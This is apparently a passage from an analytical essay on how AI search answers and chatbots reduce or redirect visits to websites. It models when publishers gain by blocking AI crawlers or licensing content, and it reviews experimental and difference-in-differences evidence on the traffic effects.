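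AI Overviews were harder to refuse separately. In June 2026 Google began testing a setting that removes a site from its AI answers, and said that using it would not affect the site's ranking in ordinary results. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* cites tracking data showing that Google had begun placing its Top Stories links inside some AI Overviews, so news publishers that opt out of AI Overviews could also lose their place in Top Stories.

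In the model, closing also ends the loss, since e does not appear in wq − k. In practice, AI answers can still divert a site's readers using material from other sources. Agarwal and Sen found in a field experiment that AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 39.8%, and they conclude that a site is unlikely to get traffic when an Overview appears, whether the site has opted in or out. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help* adds that rivals that stay in would receive the citations.

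A small change to the model allows for both facts. Suppose that a site refuses the AI crawler, stays in ordinary search, and earns:

r(1 − d)q − k

Let d be the share of its search income that a site still loses to AI answers after refusing. Refusing is better than staying open only if r(e − d)q is greater than k. With r = 1, k = 0.1 and e = 0.7, a site whose refusal lowers d to 0.5 gains if its quality q is above one half. If refusal lowers d to 0.1, the site gains if q is above one sixth. If d stays at 0.7, no site gains at any quality.

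The dehumidifier reviewers are close to that last case, because the AI developer can read eleven other reviews. For them d might even be higher than e, since they would also lose the visits that citations bring. A newspaper with an exclusive investigation can expect a much lower d, at least until other outlets repeat its findings.

This changes the prediction about when sites leave. In Peyronnet's version, a large enough e drives the best sites out. In the amended version, e and d can rise together, so a site can lose almost all its search visits and still do no better by refusing. That may explain better than the dead zone does why many sites stay open. Something other than visits must then explain why news publishers block so heavily, and those publishers mostly talk about payment.

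Selling needs its own place in the comparison. Peyronnet counts licence income as part of w, so only closed sites receive it, but News Corp's titles have a licence with OpenAI and still appear in ordinary search. A seller of that kind earns roughly:

r(1 − e)q + L − c

Selling beats staying open for free whenever the licence fee, L, is larger than the cost of negotiating and running the contract, c, provided that the licence doesn't cause AI answers to take more visits. Peyronnet discusses this option as "conditional access", where a site admits crawlers in return for citation or payment, but leaves it out of the equations.

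Getting an offer is hard because one site's refusal has little effect on an AI developer. Peyronnet therefore suggests collective bargaining for smaller publishers. He also proposes tying licence fees to the flow of new material instead of the archive, so that the payment supports the continued publishing that the developer depends on. He doesn't expect payment to be enough when several AI developers compete, because each would still gain by keeping more visitors for itself.

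### What owners would need to know

To apply the comparison, an owner has to estimate the visits lost, the cost of closing and the income available from alternatives. In the worked example, an error of 0.1 in w or k moves the closing threshold by 0.1, which could easily change the decision.

Owners have limited information even about visits to their own sites. The reports Google introduced with its new setting showed how often a site's pages appeared in AI answers, which pages appeared and in which countries, but not how many clicks they received. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*, reported in November that some publishers, including the Daily Mail, wanted click data before they tried the setting. Google had until 3 December to provide it in the UK. Click data would help an owner estimate e, but somebody has to refuse and track the site's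 visits to find d, the share lost even after refusing.

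## How many visits AI answers take from sites and how many they send back

An owner can now start from published measurements to estimate e, the share of search income that AI answers take. These range from a loss of two fifths of clicks to a gain in activity, partly because AI answers can both reduce and increase visits.

### Substitution and discovery

Substitution, the reading of an answer in place of a page, lowers visits. Discovery raises them. An AI answer can cite a site that the user would never have scrolled down to, and some users will follow the link. AI answers might also make searching so convenient that people search more often. Visits from search are the product of two numbers:

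visits = number of searches × clicks per search

If AI answers halved the second number and doubled the first, sites would lose nothing.

Publishers misjudged how Google News, which gathers headlines from many outlets, affected their readership. They had long complained that it took their readers, but after it closed in Spain in December 2014, people there read about 20% less news, according to research reviewed in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026). This result is a weak guide to the effect of AI Overviews, which often give the whole answer. Google News showed only a headline and a sentence or two, so a reader who wanted the story had to click.

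### Hiding AI Overviews from randomly chosen users

The best evidence on Google Search comes from Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They built a Chrome extension that records searches and clicks and can change the results page before the user sees it. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States used it for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned them to three groups. For 374 people, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. For the remaining 295, it sent every search to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

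Chance decided who saw AI Overviews, so a large difference in clicks between the first two groups almost certainly comes from the overviews rather than from prior differences between the people in them. Over 95% of people in those groups noticed no change or were unsure whether anything had changed, so they are unlikely to have altered their behaviour to suit the researchers.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
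|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites per search, where Google produced an overview | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Share of those searches with no such click | 73% | 54% |
| Clicks to outside sites per search, where Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The first two rows come from the June 2026 revision, as PPC Land reports it, and the third from the April draft. When an overview appeared, it cut clicks to outside sites by 39.8% and raised the share of searches without a click by 34.5%. The third row is a check on the method, covering pages where the extension changed nothing, and there the two groups clicked about equally often.

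Agarwal and Sen also found no sign that the convenience of overviews led people to search much more. People who saw overviews made about 98 searches each in the two weeks, about five more than people who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. They found that links inside the overviews received about 8% of all clicks. The 39.8% figure already takes those visits into account, because the researchers counted clicks to outside sites from anywhere on the page.

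Ad clicks did not change, but the experiment could have missed a small effect because people click ads only about twice in every hundred of these searches.

Google has argued that overviews remove the less valuable visits, and its head of search, Liz Reid, called those that remain "higher-quality clicks". The revised paper tests this by comparing whether people pressed the back button after clicking, whether they left within ten seconds, and how long they stayed. None of the three differed between the groups, so the lost visits seem to have been about as good as the ones that remained.

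Users with and without the overviews both rated their satisfaction with Google Search at about 4 out of 5, and they gave similar marks for the quality of information and the ease of finding it. These ratings are weaker evidence than the click counts, because a five-point rating given after two weeks might not reflect a few seconds saved per search and doesn't show whether people found correct answers.

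The losses were concentrated in searches for information, which made up 71% of searches and lost 0.26 clicks each. The researchers detected no effect on searches meant to reach a known site or to buy something, but their samples of these were small. Position also seemed to matter. Over 87% of overviews appeared at the very top of the page, and removing one from there raised clicks by 88%, while removing one from lower down had no effect. Google chooses the position, though, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of question that get an overview at the top.

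A question about which dehumidifier to buy is mostly a search for information, so the review site is in the group that loses visits. The 80% loss imagined for it is about twice what the experiment measured on affected searches. In Peyronnet's first worked example, the threshold for closing is 0.5, so a 40% loss would not close any site. An individual site can lose much more than the average. The top search result, which used to get the most clicks, lost the most.

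### From affected searches to all searches

The 39.8% loss applies only to searches that produced an overview, which were 41% of the total. If each of those searches lost 0.25 clicks, the average loss across all searches was about 0.10 clicks. People with overviews hidden made 0.64 clicks per search overall, so overviews removed roughly 16% of the visits that Google would otherwise have sent.

That average will rise if Google shows overviews more often, and estimates of how often it shows them vary widely. Outside audits have found overviews on about 18% of searches. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, submitted 5,000 real users' queries to Google from a simulated phone in New Jersey in December 2025 and got an overview for 51.5% of them.

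How often AI overviews appear depends more on the kind of query than on the method of counting. In the same tests, Grossman and colleagues got overviews for 94.6% of complex questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, 17.4% of product keywords typed by shoppers, and 8.1% of trending queries. A newspaper that depends on breaking news is therefore much less exposed than a site that explains things. Longer queries and queries phrased as questions also produced more overviews, so "quiet dehumidifier for a cold basement" is more likely to produce one than "dehumidifier".

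The sample has several limits:

- All the participants were in the United States, and the researchers recruited them through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies.
- They used Google and desktop Chrome as their main tools. Nobody's phone searches counted, and an overview fills much more of a phone's screen.
- They had to be active. In the 20 days before the study they needed at least 10 visits to Google, visits to 25 different sites and 10 days of browsing. Of 3,710 people who began the screening, 1,065 took part. The plan in the AEA RCT Registry's *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* had been for about 1,500.
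- Two weeks is too short to show how habits change, and the experiment measured clicks across the whole web, not the income of any one site.

AI overviews reduced clicks more among people over 37 and people comfortable with AI tools, so the average effect would change with a different mix of users. Still, the effect appeared in every group the researchers examined.

Less controlled measurements mostly also find fewer clicks when AI summaries appear. The Pew Research Center, which doesn't sell search services, tracked 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary result on 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of searches without one. Google called the method flawed and the set of queries skewed. Questions that trigger a summary might get fewer clicks anyway, but the experiment suggests that this bias is small. Among its participants who used search as usual, searches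 with an overview got about 40% fewer clicks than searches without one, close to the reduction the researchers measured by hiding overviews.

Ahrefs, which has a commercial interest because it sells software that helps sites rank in search, put the loss for top-ranking pages at 34.5% in April 2025 and 58% in February 2026. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade body for premium publishers, in which members reported a median year-on-year fall of 10% in visits from Google Search over eight weeks in mid-2025.

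These before-and-after figures cannot separate the effect of AI answers from that of other changes. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites a finding by the marketing agency Seer Interactive that click rates fell by 41% in a year even on searches with no AI Overview, for unclear reasons. It also cites SparkToro's estimate that 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to another site. Many searches ended that way long before AI Overviews existed, so AI Overviews account for only part of that 68%.

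### Comparing Wikipedia with itself in other languages

Researchers often use difference-in-differences to study what happened to one large site over many months, which an experiment on individual users cannot show. The method compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period.

Suppose an English article got 1,000 visits a month from search before AI Overviews and 800 after. Visits to the German version, whose readers mostly didn't see overviews, fell 15%, from 400 to 340. Without overviews, the English article would presumably also have fallen 15%, to 850. The estimated effect of overviews is the difference between 850 and 800, a 5.9% drop. This method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without overviews, visits to both articles would have changed in the same proportion. Researchers can't observe that, so they check whether the two moved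 together before overviews were introduced.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates how Google's AI Overviews affected visits to Wikipedia. Google gave AI Overviews to all US users in May 2024 and reached other countries and languages later, so the English edition was affected first. The revised version of the paper compares about 500,000 English articles with their German counterparts and about 530,000 with their French ones. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German and 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but a commercial site losing that many visits would lose roughly $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month in advertising revenue, under the paper's assumptions about advertising rates.

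The paper's first version, from February 2026, estimated the loss at about 15%. The revision counted visits arriving from search engines instead of all page views, and it replaced the original comparison languages, which were Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. The most important change was probably that the revision compared the proportion lost rather than the number lost.

In the invented article, the German version lost 60 visits. If the English version would also have lost exactly 60, it should have fallen to 940, and the actual 800 looks like a loss of 14.9% instead of the 5.9% that a proportional comparison gives. English articles get many times more readers than the others, so they lose many more views in any general decline. In the February version's averages, views per English article fell by about 17% between the two periods, and views in the four comparison editions taken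 together fell by about 14%. A proportional comparison of those figures gives an effect of about 4%. The revised method is better, and the 15% figure that other papers still cite is probably too high.

A test on the months before May 2024 found no false effect, which supports the revised estimate. But the estimate remains statistically clear only if the editions' trends diverged after the launch by less than 35–40% of the largest divergence seen before it, which isn't a wide margin. It also depends heavily on the choice of comparison. The loss was 16.53% when compared with the Japanese edition over a shorter period, ending before Google brought overviews to Japan. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat that figure only as evidence of the effect's direction, because the Japanese edition has a different kind of audience.

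A 5% loss on Wikipedia is compatible with a 40% loss in the experiment, because the experiment's figure covers only searches that showed an overview. The Wikipedia figure covers all visits to the English edition from search engines, including visits from countries without overviews and from searches that didn't produce one. Suppose that 40% of those visits came from the United States, that 30% of US searches showed an overview, and that those searches lost 40% of their clicks. The total loss would be 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 4.8%. The first two numbers are illustrative but not extreme.

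The count also leaves out the other pages a lost visitor would have viewed on the same site. About 40% of Wikipedia's traffic comes from readers moving from one article to another, and other sites lose follow-on page views too.

### What happens after people take up a chatbot

AI Overviews appear within a user's search, but a chatbot can replace the search, so researchers have to track users' behavior rather than results pages.

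Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, used desktop browsing records from 2022 and 2023 to estimate how adopting a chatbot changes what people do online. They counted someone as an adopter after three consecutive weeks of chatbot use, which gave them 2,041 adopters. Because people adopted at different times, the researchers could use staggered difference-in-differences, comparing each week's new adopters with people who took up a chatbot later.

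For almost five months, adopters searched about as much as before. From the 20th week on, they made 21.7% fewer searches. Searches containing a question word such as "how" or "why" fell by a third, while searches for the name of a website stayed about the same. The authors think people needed time to learn which questions a chatbot could handle.

The effect depended on a site's size. Traffic to the 500 most visited sites did not fall measurably. Traffic to all other sites fell by 26%, and the smallest sites, which together receive a quarter of all traffic, lost 41.8%. The 26% estimate is imprecise and passes only the loosest of the usual tests of statistical significance. It is still a concern for a site like our dehumidifier reviewers', which gets most of its visitors from search.

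Chatbots in 2023 mostly gave no links, so Padilla and colleagues measured how much chatbot use replaced visits to sites, with almost no new visits from chatbots to offset the loss. They studied early adopters, who may differ from people who began using chatbots later.

Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, reached a more optimistic conclusion using the same company's records for 2019 to 2024. People visited a larger number of different websites after adopting a chatbot, and the increase lasted. Their searches rose briefly and did not fall afterward. The researchers also recorded the browsing of 308 people from May 2025. These people visited an average of 20.8 sites in sessions where they used both a chatbot and a search engine, compared with 17.1 in sessions where they used search alone.

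Both findings can be true, because a person can visit more different sites while making fewer visits to small ones, and the later data include chatbots that give links. Chatbots also may not have caused the increase, since people may take one up because they have started a demanding project that would send them to more sites anyway. Padilla and colleagues tried to remove this kind of bias by adjusting for each person's use of email, shopping and news sites, and they checked that adoption did not change that use. Their study is more relevant to an owner who depends on search, because it measures the volume of traffic and separates small sites from large ones.

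Question-and-answer sites were the first to show the effect. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs that found the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Padilla and colleagues also found a fall in adopters' visits to Stack Overflow, though only 287 people in their sample used it regularly. The loss is worse for such a site than for a newspaper because its users write the content. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, the site gets neither the question nor its answers.

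Wikipedia held up better at first. Padilla and colleagues found no measurable change in adopters' visits in 2023, and they suggest that chatbots were then too unreliable on facts to replace an encyclopedia. But Lyu and colleagues found that popular new articles lost more readers and editors when ChatGPT could produce similar text. UCLA Anderson Review reports that by 2025, human page views across Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in a year. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, blamed generative AI and social media. The 8% figure has no comparison group, but it is consistent with the view that chatbots have become reliable enough to replace some visits to Wikipedia.

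### Why Reddit gained

Reddit is the main case where AI answers seem to have sent a site more visits than they took. Google lists both adult and other Reddit communities in ordinary search results, but it does not use the adult ones in AI Overviews. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the adult communities as an unaffected comparison group. They followed 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025 and treated 15 August 2024, when Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries, as the start of the effect.

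Relative to the adult communities, the other communities gained 12.0% in daily comments and 12.4% in the number of people commenting. Because the two rates are nearly equal, the gain came from new participants, not from regulars writing more. Small and mid-sized communities had the largest percentage gains, up to 56% in comments, which fits the idea that overviews lead people to communities they wouldn't have found otherwise.

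The researchers attribute the contrast with Wikipedia to the type of content. Readers who want a fact can get it from a summary, but those who want to know what something is like need the discussion itself, and a summary draws them to it. The researchers used an AI model to sort the communities into those built on facts and those built on experience and opinion, and the gain in comments was 2.3 times as large in the second group. A site that publishes noise measurements for dehumidifiers mostly offers facts, whereas a forum where owners complain about living with the machines offers something harder to summarise.

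In August 2025 Google launched AI Mode worldwide, which let people ask follow-up questions without leaving Google. The extra gain in comments for experience-based communities then disappeared, and their extra gain in commenters fell by 59%. Experience-based and fact-based communities were both still ahead of the adult ones, by between four and five comments a day, but the advantage of experience-based communities over fact-based ones had nearly gone. If this holds, the kind of content that is safe from AI answers depends on the quality of the interface, which is improving.

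The result is also limited evidence about visits, because the researchers counted comments and most people who read Reddit never write one. A platform could lose many casual readers and still gain commenters. This may have happened to Reddit, since Reuters linked its move to a logged-in experience in October 2026 to falling visits from Google.

The adult communities are also an odd comparison group, because many exist to share pictures and almost none of their participants appear in the rest of Reddit. Anything else that favoured Reddit's ordinary communities after mid-2024 would look like an effect of AI Overviews. Zhang and colleagues tested three such events, including Google's licensing deal with Reddit and a large change to its search rankings, and found no jump in comments in the month after any of them. That test would have missed a slower change. Their result holds only if the two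 groups' trends diverged for other reasons after the launch by less than about 30% of the largest divergence before it, so it is less secure than the randomised experiment. I think it is good evidence that AI answers don't harm every kind of site equally, but weak evidence for the exact size of Reddit's gain.

### What AI services send back

Google's AI answers send few visits to other sites. Links inside AI Overviews supplied about 8% of clicks in the experiment. People whom the extension sent to AI Mode clicked through to outside sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for people using Google as usual. Agarwal and Sen present this comparison as exploratory because many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or found ways around the extension, and those who stayed rated the service much lower. People who choose AI Mode themselves might behave differently.

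Chatbots may send people to other sites more often than publishers assume. Gholami and colleagues found that people went on to other sites about as often after using a chatbot as after using a search engine, though not necessarily through a link in the answer. These visits were spread over at least as many sites. But even among chatbot users, only about 8% of browsing sessions involved a chatbot, so the total number of onward visits is too small to replace what a site loses from search.

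Owners often judge an AI developer by pages crawled per visit, the number of pages its crawlers copy from a site divided by the number of visits its products send there. Google's ratio was two at first. Suppose a crawler fetches all 200 of the review site's pages every day, or 6,000 a month, and the developer's chatbot sends the site 12 readers a month. The ratio is then 500. This measure combines the cost of serving a crawler and the benefit of admitting it in one number, which makes it appealing in arguments about payment.

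The ratio of pages crawled to visits sent back is easy to misread. Training crawlers never lead directly to a visit, so a developer that is collecting text for a new model looks worse than one that has finished, even if both send the same number of readers. The ratio is also too high because some visits from chatbot apps reach a site without any record of where they came from.

The companies best placed to calculate the ratio of crawler requests to visits sent back across many sites have a commercial interest in the result. Cloudflare and TollBit see crawlers' requests to their customers' sites, but they also sell ways to block or charge those crawlers, so a high ratio helps their sales. Google knows how many clicks its AI answers produce, but it benefits from a low ratio. A site owner can avoid relying on these companies by calculating the ratio from its own server logs, counting retrieval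 crawlers separately from training crawlers.

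## What blocking does to the blocking site's own traffic

A site owner can see from server logs how many readers an AI developer sends now, but estimating how many visits the site would get after blocking the developer's crawlers requires a comparison with similar sites that didn't block them. In the best-known comparison, *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025), Zhao and Berman reported that blocking cut visits to large publishers by 23%. Their April 2026 revision, retitled *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, puts the loss at about 7%.

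### Comparing early blockers with late ones

Zhao and Berman followed 30 large news sites. Most belong to newspapers or broadcasters, such as The New York Times and CNN, but the list also includes ESPN, the games site IGN and the gossip site TMZ. From mid-2023 on, 24 of the 30 added rules against AI crawlers to their robots.txt files. They did so in different weeks, which allows a staggered difference-in-differences comparison with the sites that blocked late or never.

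Suppose that newspaper A blocks in September 2023 and newspaper B waits until December. In the six weeks after A blocks, its weekly visits fall from 1,000,000 to 960,000, while B's rise from 500,000 to 515,000. Zhao and Berman use natural logarithms so that a given percentage change counts the same at a large site and a small one. A's change is ln(0.96), or −0.041, and B's is ln(1.03), or 0.030. The estimated effect of blocking is the difference, about −0.07, which means that A has about 7% fewer visits than if its traffic had changed by the same percentage as B's. B leaves the comparison in December because it has blocked too. Zhao and Berman make this comparison for every group of sites that blocked in the same week, and then average the results.

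They use data from November 2022 to May 2024 and look at the 12 weeks before each site blocked and the six weeks after. They stop in May 2024 because Google then introduced AI Overviews, which would have mixed a second cause into the estimate. The visit counts come from three companies. SimilarWeb and Semrush estimate visits worldwide, and such estimates may include some bots. Comscore records the desktop browsing of a panel of US households, so a fall there has to come from people. PPC Land gives the revised estimates, which convert to percentages as follows:

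| Source of visit counts | Change in log weekly visits | Change in visits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −0.074 | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −0.069 | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | −0.065 | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

Only the SimilarWeb interval excludes zero, and only narrowly. The close agreement among the three estimates makes it unlikely that bots or one company's counting errors produced the fall. It is weaker evidence that blocking was the cause, because all three companies measured largely the same sites around the same dates. Anything else that affected the blockers' traffic in late 2023, when most of them blocked, would appear in all three rows.

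The loss may not last. Zhao and Berman followed sites for 24 weeks after blocking, and the estimates stayed negative but were no longer distinguishable from zero after about 20 weeks. Either the effect faded, or the estimates became too noisy to detect it. Noise is quite possible, because fewer sites remained for comparison as more of them blocked.

Larger publishers seem to lose more traffic, but the estimates are too uncertain to say with confidence that the size groups differ. Among the 50 largest publishers by Semrush rank, blocking was associated with a loss of 6.7%. For ranks 51 to 100 the loss was 3.3%, which could easily be due to chance, and for ranks 101 to 500 the estimate was slightly positive, which could also be due to chance. In the paper's December 2025 text, the Comscore estimates were −4.7% for the largest sites and +2.5% for the smallest, and the interval around each estimate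 contained the other. The study provides no evidence of a loss or a gain for a site as small as the dehumidifier reviewers', which also doesn't publish news.

### Tests for a false result

The evidence does not support the most obvious worry, that publishers blocked because they were already losing readers. Visits to the blocking sites and the comparison sites moved together in the weeks before blocking, and a recent fall in visits did not predict a block.

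Zhao and Berman also ran placebo tests, which repeat the whole calculation with invented blocking dates. A sound method should then find no effect. They did this in three ways, with 50 random draws each:

- They gave the real blockers random dates from the period before they actually blocked.
- They gave random dates to sites that never blocked, and left the real blockers out.
- They gave random dates to sites that never blocked, and added the real blockers' earlier weeks as extra comparisons.

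The invented dates gave effects centred near zero, and according to PPC Land no draw in any version produced a fall as large as the real one. By chance alone, a result more extreme than all 50 draws would occur about once in 51 tries. The version with only non-blockers is the weakest of the three, because few of the 30 sites never blocked.

The blockers also made no important changes to the rest of their robots.txt files at the time. But they may have made changes outside the file, such as tightening their paywalls or moving from advertising to subscriptions, and either would reduce visits.

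Seasonal changes in traffic could also distort the results. Visits to ESPN and CBS Sports, both in the sample, rise when the American football season starts in September, and blocking was spreading at that time in 2023. If sports sites were more common among those that blocked late or never, newspapers that blocked in August would seem to lose traffic by comparison. The placebo tests on real blockers would probably miss this because they spread the invented dates over many months, while the real dates were bunched together.

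### Why the first version said 23%

The December 2025 paper reported that blocking cut total visits by 23.1% and human visits by 13.9%. These figures spread quickly and people still use them. PPC Land quoted both in an article on whether blocking stops AI systems from citing a site. In a later report on the revision, PPC Land attributed the change to measuring weekly instead of monthly and to "updated methodology".

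The December-dated text contains a good deal of the correction already. Its abstract gives the monthly losses, but its results section has weekly estimates that are much smaller:

| Text | Unit of time | Total visits (SimilarWeb) | Human visits (Comscore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, abstract | month | −23.1% | −13.9% |
| December 2025, results section | week | −9.8% | −9.4%, could be chance |
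| April 2026 | week | −7.1% | −6.3%, could be chance |

The December estimate for human visits also depended on the method. Two other ways of building the comparison gave losses of 3.2% and 0.5% instead of 9.4%, both of which could easily be due to chance. Zhao and Berman report that in the revision both alternatives give negative estimates with all three data sources.

Neither text explains in detail why the monthly data showed a much larger loss. The period covered may be part of the reason. The SimilarWeb data in the first version ran to July 2025, more than a year after AI Overviews arrived, while the revision stops at May 2024. Over a long period after blocking, other differences between early and late blockers can build up, and the estimate then counts them as effects of the block. The 7% estimate is the better one, and it replaces the earlier 23%.

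### Whether AI products could have caused the loss

Zhao and Berman think the loss of traffic came mainly from missing mentions in AI answers, so fewer people went directly to the publisher's site. They think lost links are less likely to be the main cause, because AI products sent few readers to any site before May 2024.

Arithmetic supports their doubt about links. Even if blocking ended every visit from AI products, a publisher could lose 7% of all its visits this way only if those products had supplied at least 7% of them. The December text dates the emergence of visits from AI products to late 2025, two years after most of these sites blocked.

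The explanation they prefer also has trouble accounting for the size of the loss. SimilarWeb counted 6.75 billion visits to CNN in 2023, or about 130 million a week, and 7% of that is about 9 million. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023. For a site of CNN's size to lose that many visits, about one in eleven ChatGPT users would have had to skip a visit each week because an answer did not name the site.

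This explanation also doesn't fit the timing well. The crawler that news sites blocked most in 2023 was GPTBot, which only collects text for training later models, so blocking it could not have removed a newspaper from ChatGPT's answers within six weeks. Some sites also blocked ChatGPT-User, which could have had an immediate effect, but few people were using ChatGPT to read current pages then.

Zhao and Berman point out that the fall in visits to news sites before May 2024 came mostly from direct visits rather than search. That fits their explanation, but it would also fit a general loss of interest in news, or readers turning to apps. The finding covers the whole group of 30, so it is weak evidence of what separated the blockers from the rest.

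Blocking probably did not cause all of the fall in traffic that followed it, though the fall may be real. If AI products were too small to take 7% of a newspaper's visits in 2023, the true effect is probably near the small end of the SimilarWeb interval, and something else caused the rest of the fall. The study also found no sign that large sites won readers back by blocking, and this finding is better supported than the 7% figure.

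### Evidence on particular crawlers

Later studies distinguish between types of crawler, unlike Zhao and Berman's main estimate. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, reports Lin's finding that news sites lose traffic rank when they block OpenAI's search crawler, but not when they block its training crawler. This is expected, since only the search crawler affects links in ChatGPT's answers. However, rank is a coarse measure, because a site can drop several places without losing readers if its rivals grow.

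Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, measured the lost referrals directly for Perplexity, an AI search service that has shown links since it started in December 2022. They used monthly Semrush estimates for 7,736 news and media sites, of which 2,309 blocked one of Perplexity's crawlers at some point. They counted a site as blocking only if it refused a crawler that builds the search index or fetches pages for users, which keeps refusals of training out of the result. Three versions of the staggered comparison put the loss of visits from Perplexity at 46–48% (a change of −0.61 to −0.65 in log visits). Visits to blockers and other sites had moved together before the block.

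This evidence is much firmer than the estimates of total visits, because the sample is about 250 times as large and the block should affect this outcome first. The percentage is still approximate. Many small sites get no visits from Perplexity in some months, so the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms, which distorts percentages for sites with few visits.

The loss is also only about half. A site that blocks Perplexity's index crawler may still allow the one that fetches pages for users, and AI systems continue to cite many blocked sites.

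For most publishers, half of the visits from Perplexity is a tiny share of the total. If a newspaper got 1 visit in 500 from Perplexity, it would lose 1 visit in 1,000 by blocking. To lose 7% of its visits through referrals at this rate, a site would have to get about 15% of its visits from AI products that it then blocked.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at which sites pick up the lost visits. When publishers of similar size blocked Perplexity, the sites that stayed open received more visits from it. A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of these publishers that had blocked, weighted by audience, was associated with about 52% more Perplexity visits to the remaining ones. The true effect is probably much smaller, because Perplexity was growing quickly while large publishers were blocking it. Large sites that stayed open would have gained visits anyway, and the method can't fully separate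 that growth from the effect of other publishers' blocking.

Even a modest gain of this kind complicates Zhao and Berman's comparison. Suppose newspaper A blocks and loses 1% of its visits to newspaper B, which stayed open and had the same number of visits. A's visits fall by 1% and B's rise by 1%, so a difference-in-differences estimate would put A's loss at 2%. The AI audience was small in 2023, so this effect can explain little of the 7%, but it will matter more in later studies.

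None of this evidence shows what happens when a site lets crawlers back in. Zhao and Berman, and Zhou and colleagues, both discard a site's data from the point where it lifts the block. This keeps their method clean but excludes the cases that would interest a publisher considering unblocking.

### What has changed since 2023

The 7% estimate applies to a decision that hardly any publisher faces now. In the second half of 2023, a news site could refuse one or two well-known crawlers, mostly ones that collected training data, and AI products sent few readers. A site that refuses retrieval in late 2026 gives up links in ChatGPT's search, Perplexity and Claude, which all have far more users than in 2023. Refusing therefore almost certainly loses a site more referrals than it did then. The possible benefit has also grown, because AI answers now replace more visits, and refusing could in principle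 win some of them back.

Blocking is also stronger now than in 2023, when blocks were mostly lines in a text file. Some large publishers now refuse every crawler they have not approved and enforce this by technical means.

An owner with many similar pages can run a better test than any of these studies by blocking OAI-SearchBot from a randomly chosen half of the site's folders and comparing visits to the two halves over several months. Random selection keeps the owner's reasons for blocking particular pages from skewing the comparison. The test would count both lost referrals and visits gained because AI answers lack the page's content. It would miss any effect on the site's reputation, since answers could still name the site based on its unblocked half.

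### Publishers and Google News

According to research summarised by Liu, news sites had already lost visits when Google News dropped a supplier's articles, when it closed in Spain, and when it cut the text shown for German publishers that refused consent.

In the American case, Google stopped adding Associated Press articles to Google News for several weeks from late December 2009 because of a contract dispute with the news agency, while Yahoo News kept them. Chiou and Tucker, in *Content aggregation by platforms* (2017), compared the two services and found that Google News users went on to visit fewer news sites than Yahoo News users. The dispute therefore reduced visits to sites that had taken no part in it, apparently because the agency's stories had prompted readers to look further.

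A new law in Spain required news aggregators to pay publishers a fee that they could not waive, and Google closed the Spanish edition of Google News rather than pay. Calzada and Gil, in *What do news aggregators do?* (2020), estimated that daily visits to Spanish news outlets fell by 8–14%, with larger losses at less-visited outlets.

*The impact of aggregators on internet news consumption* (Athey, Mobius and Pál, 2021) instead used individual browsing records to compare people who had used Google News with similar people who had not. Besides the 20% fall in news reading, it found that former users' page views on publishers' own sites fell by about 10%. Small publishers bore nearly all of that loss, while large ones saw no clear change.

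The two estimates are hard to reconcile. If only former Google News users were affected, and they read 10% fewer pages on publishers' sites, total visits should have fallen by much less than 8–14%, because those users were a minority of readers. Visits and page views are different measures, and Google News users probably read more than most, but that may not fully explain the difference. The browsing study seems more reliable on the size of the effect because it identifies the affected people directly. Both studies find that publishers lost traffic and that small outlets lost most.

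A 2013 German law let each publisher decide whether to charge for the use of extracts. In October 2014 Google began showing only headlines for publishers that had not agreed to free use. Axel Springer, one of Germany's largest publishers, withheld permission for four titles, including Die Welt. It granted permission after about two weeks, reporting that visits to these titles had fallen by about 40% from Google Search and about 80% from Google News. Springer had a reason to stress the damage because it was accusing Google of abusing its power at the time. But its search figure is close to the result of a 2019 Google experiment, in which a similar display without extracts cut traffic to news publishers by 45%, according to a document from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that Liu cites.

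Calzada and Gil found no significant overall effect on the German outlets that opted out, but they found that total visits to Springer's outlets fell by 8%. That 8% fall is compatible with a 40% fall in visits from search if Google Search supplied about a fifth of those outlets' visits.

### A service that routes readers and one that answers them

These episodes are a good guide to how much traffic a publisher would lose by refusing Google Search, but a poor guide to how much it would lose by refusing a chatbot. Even so, publishers sometimes use them to predict the losses from refusing AI developers.

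Withholding content from a service affects a site's traffic in three ways. The site loses the readers the service used to send. It may lose others later because fewer people come across its name. It may also regain some readers who used to be satisfied by what the service showed them. With Google News, the first effect was large and the third was small, because readers had always had to click for the story.

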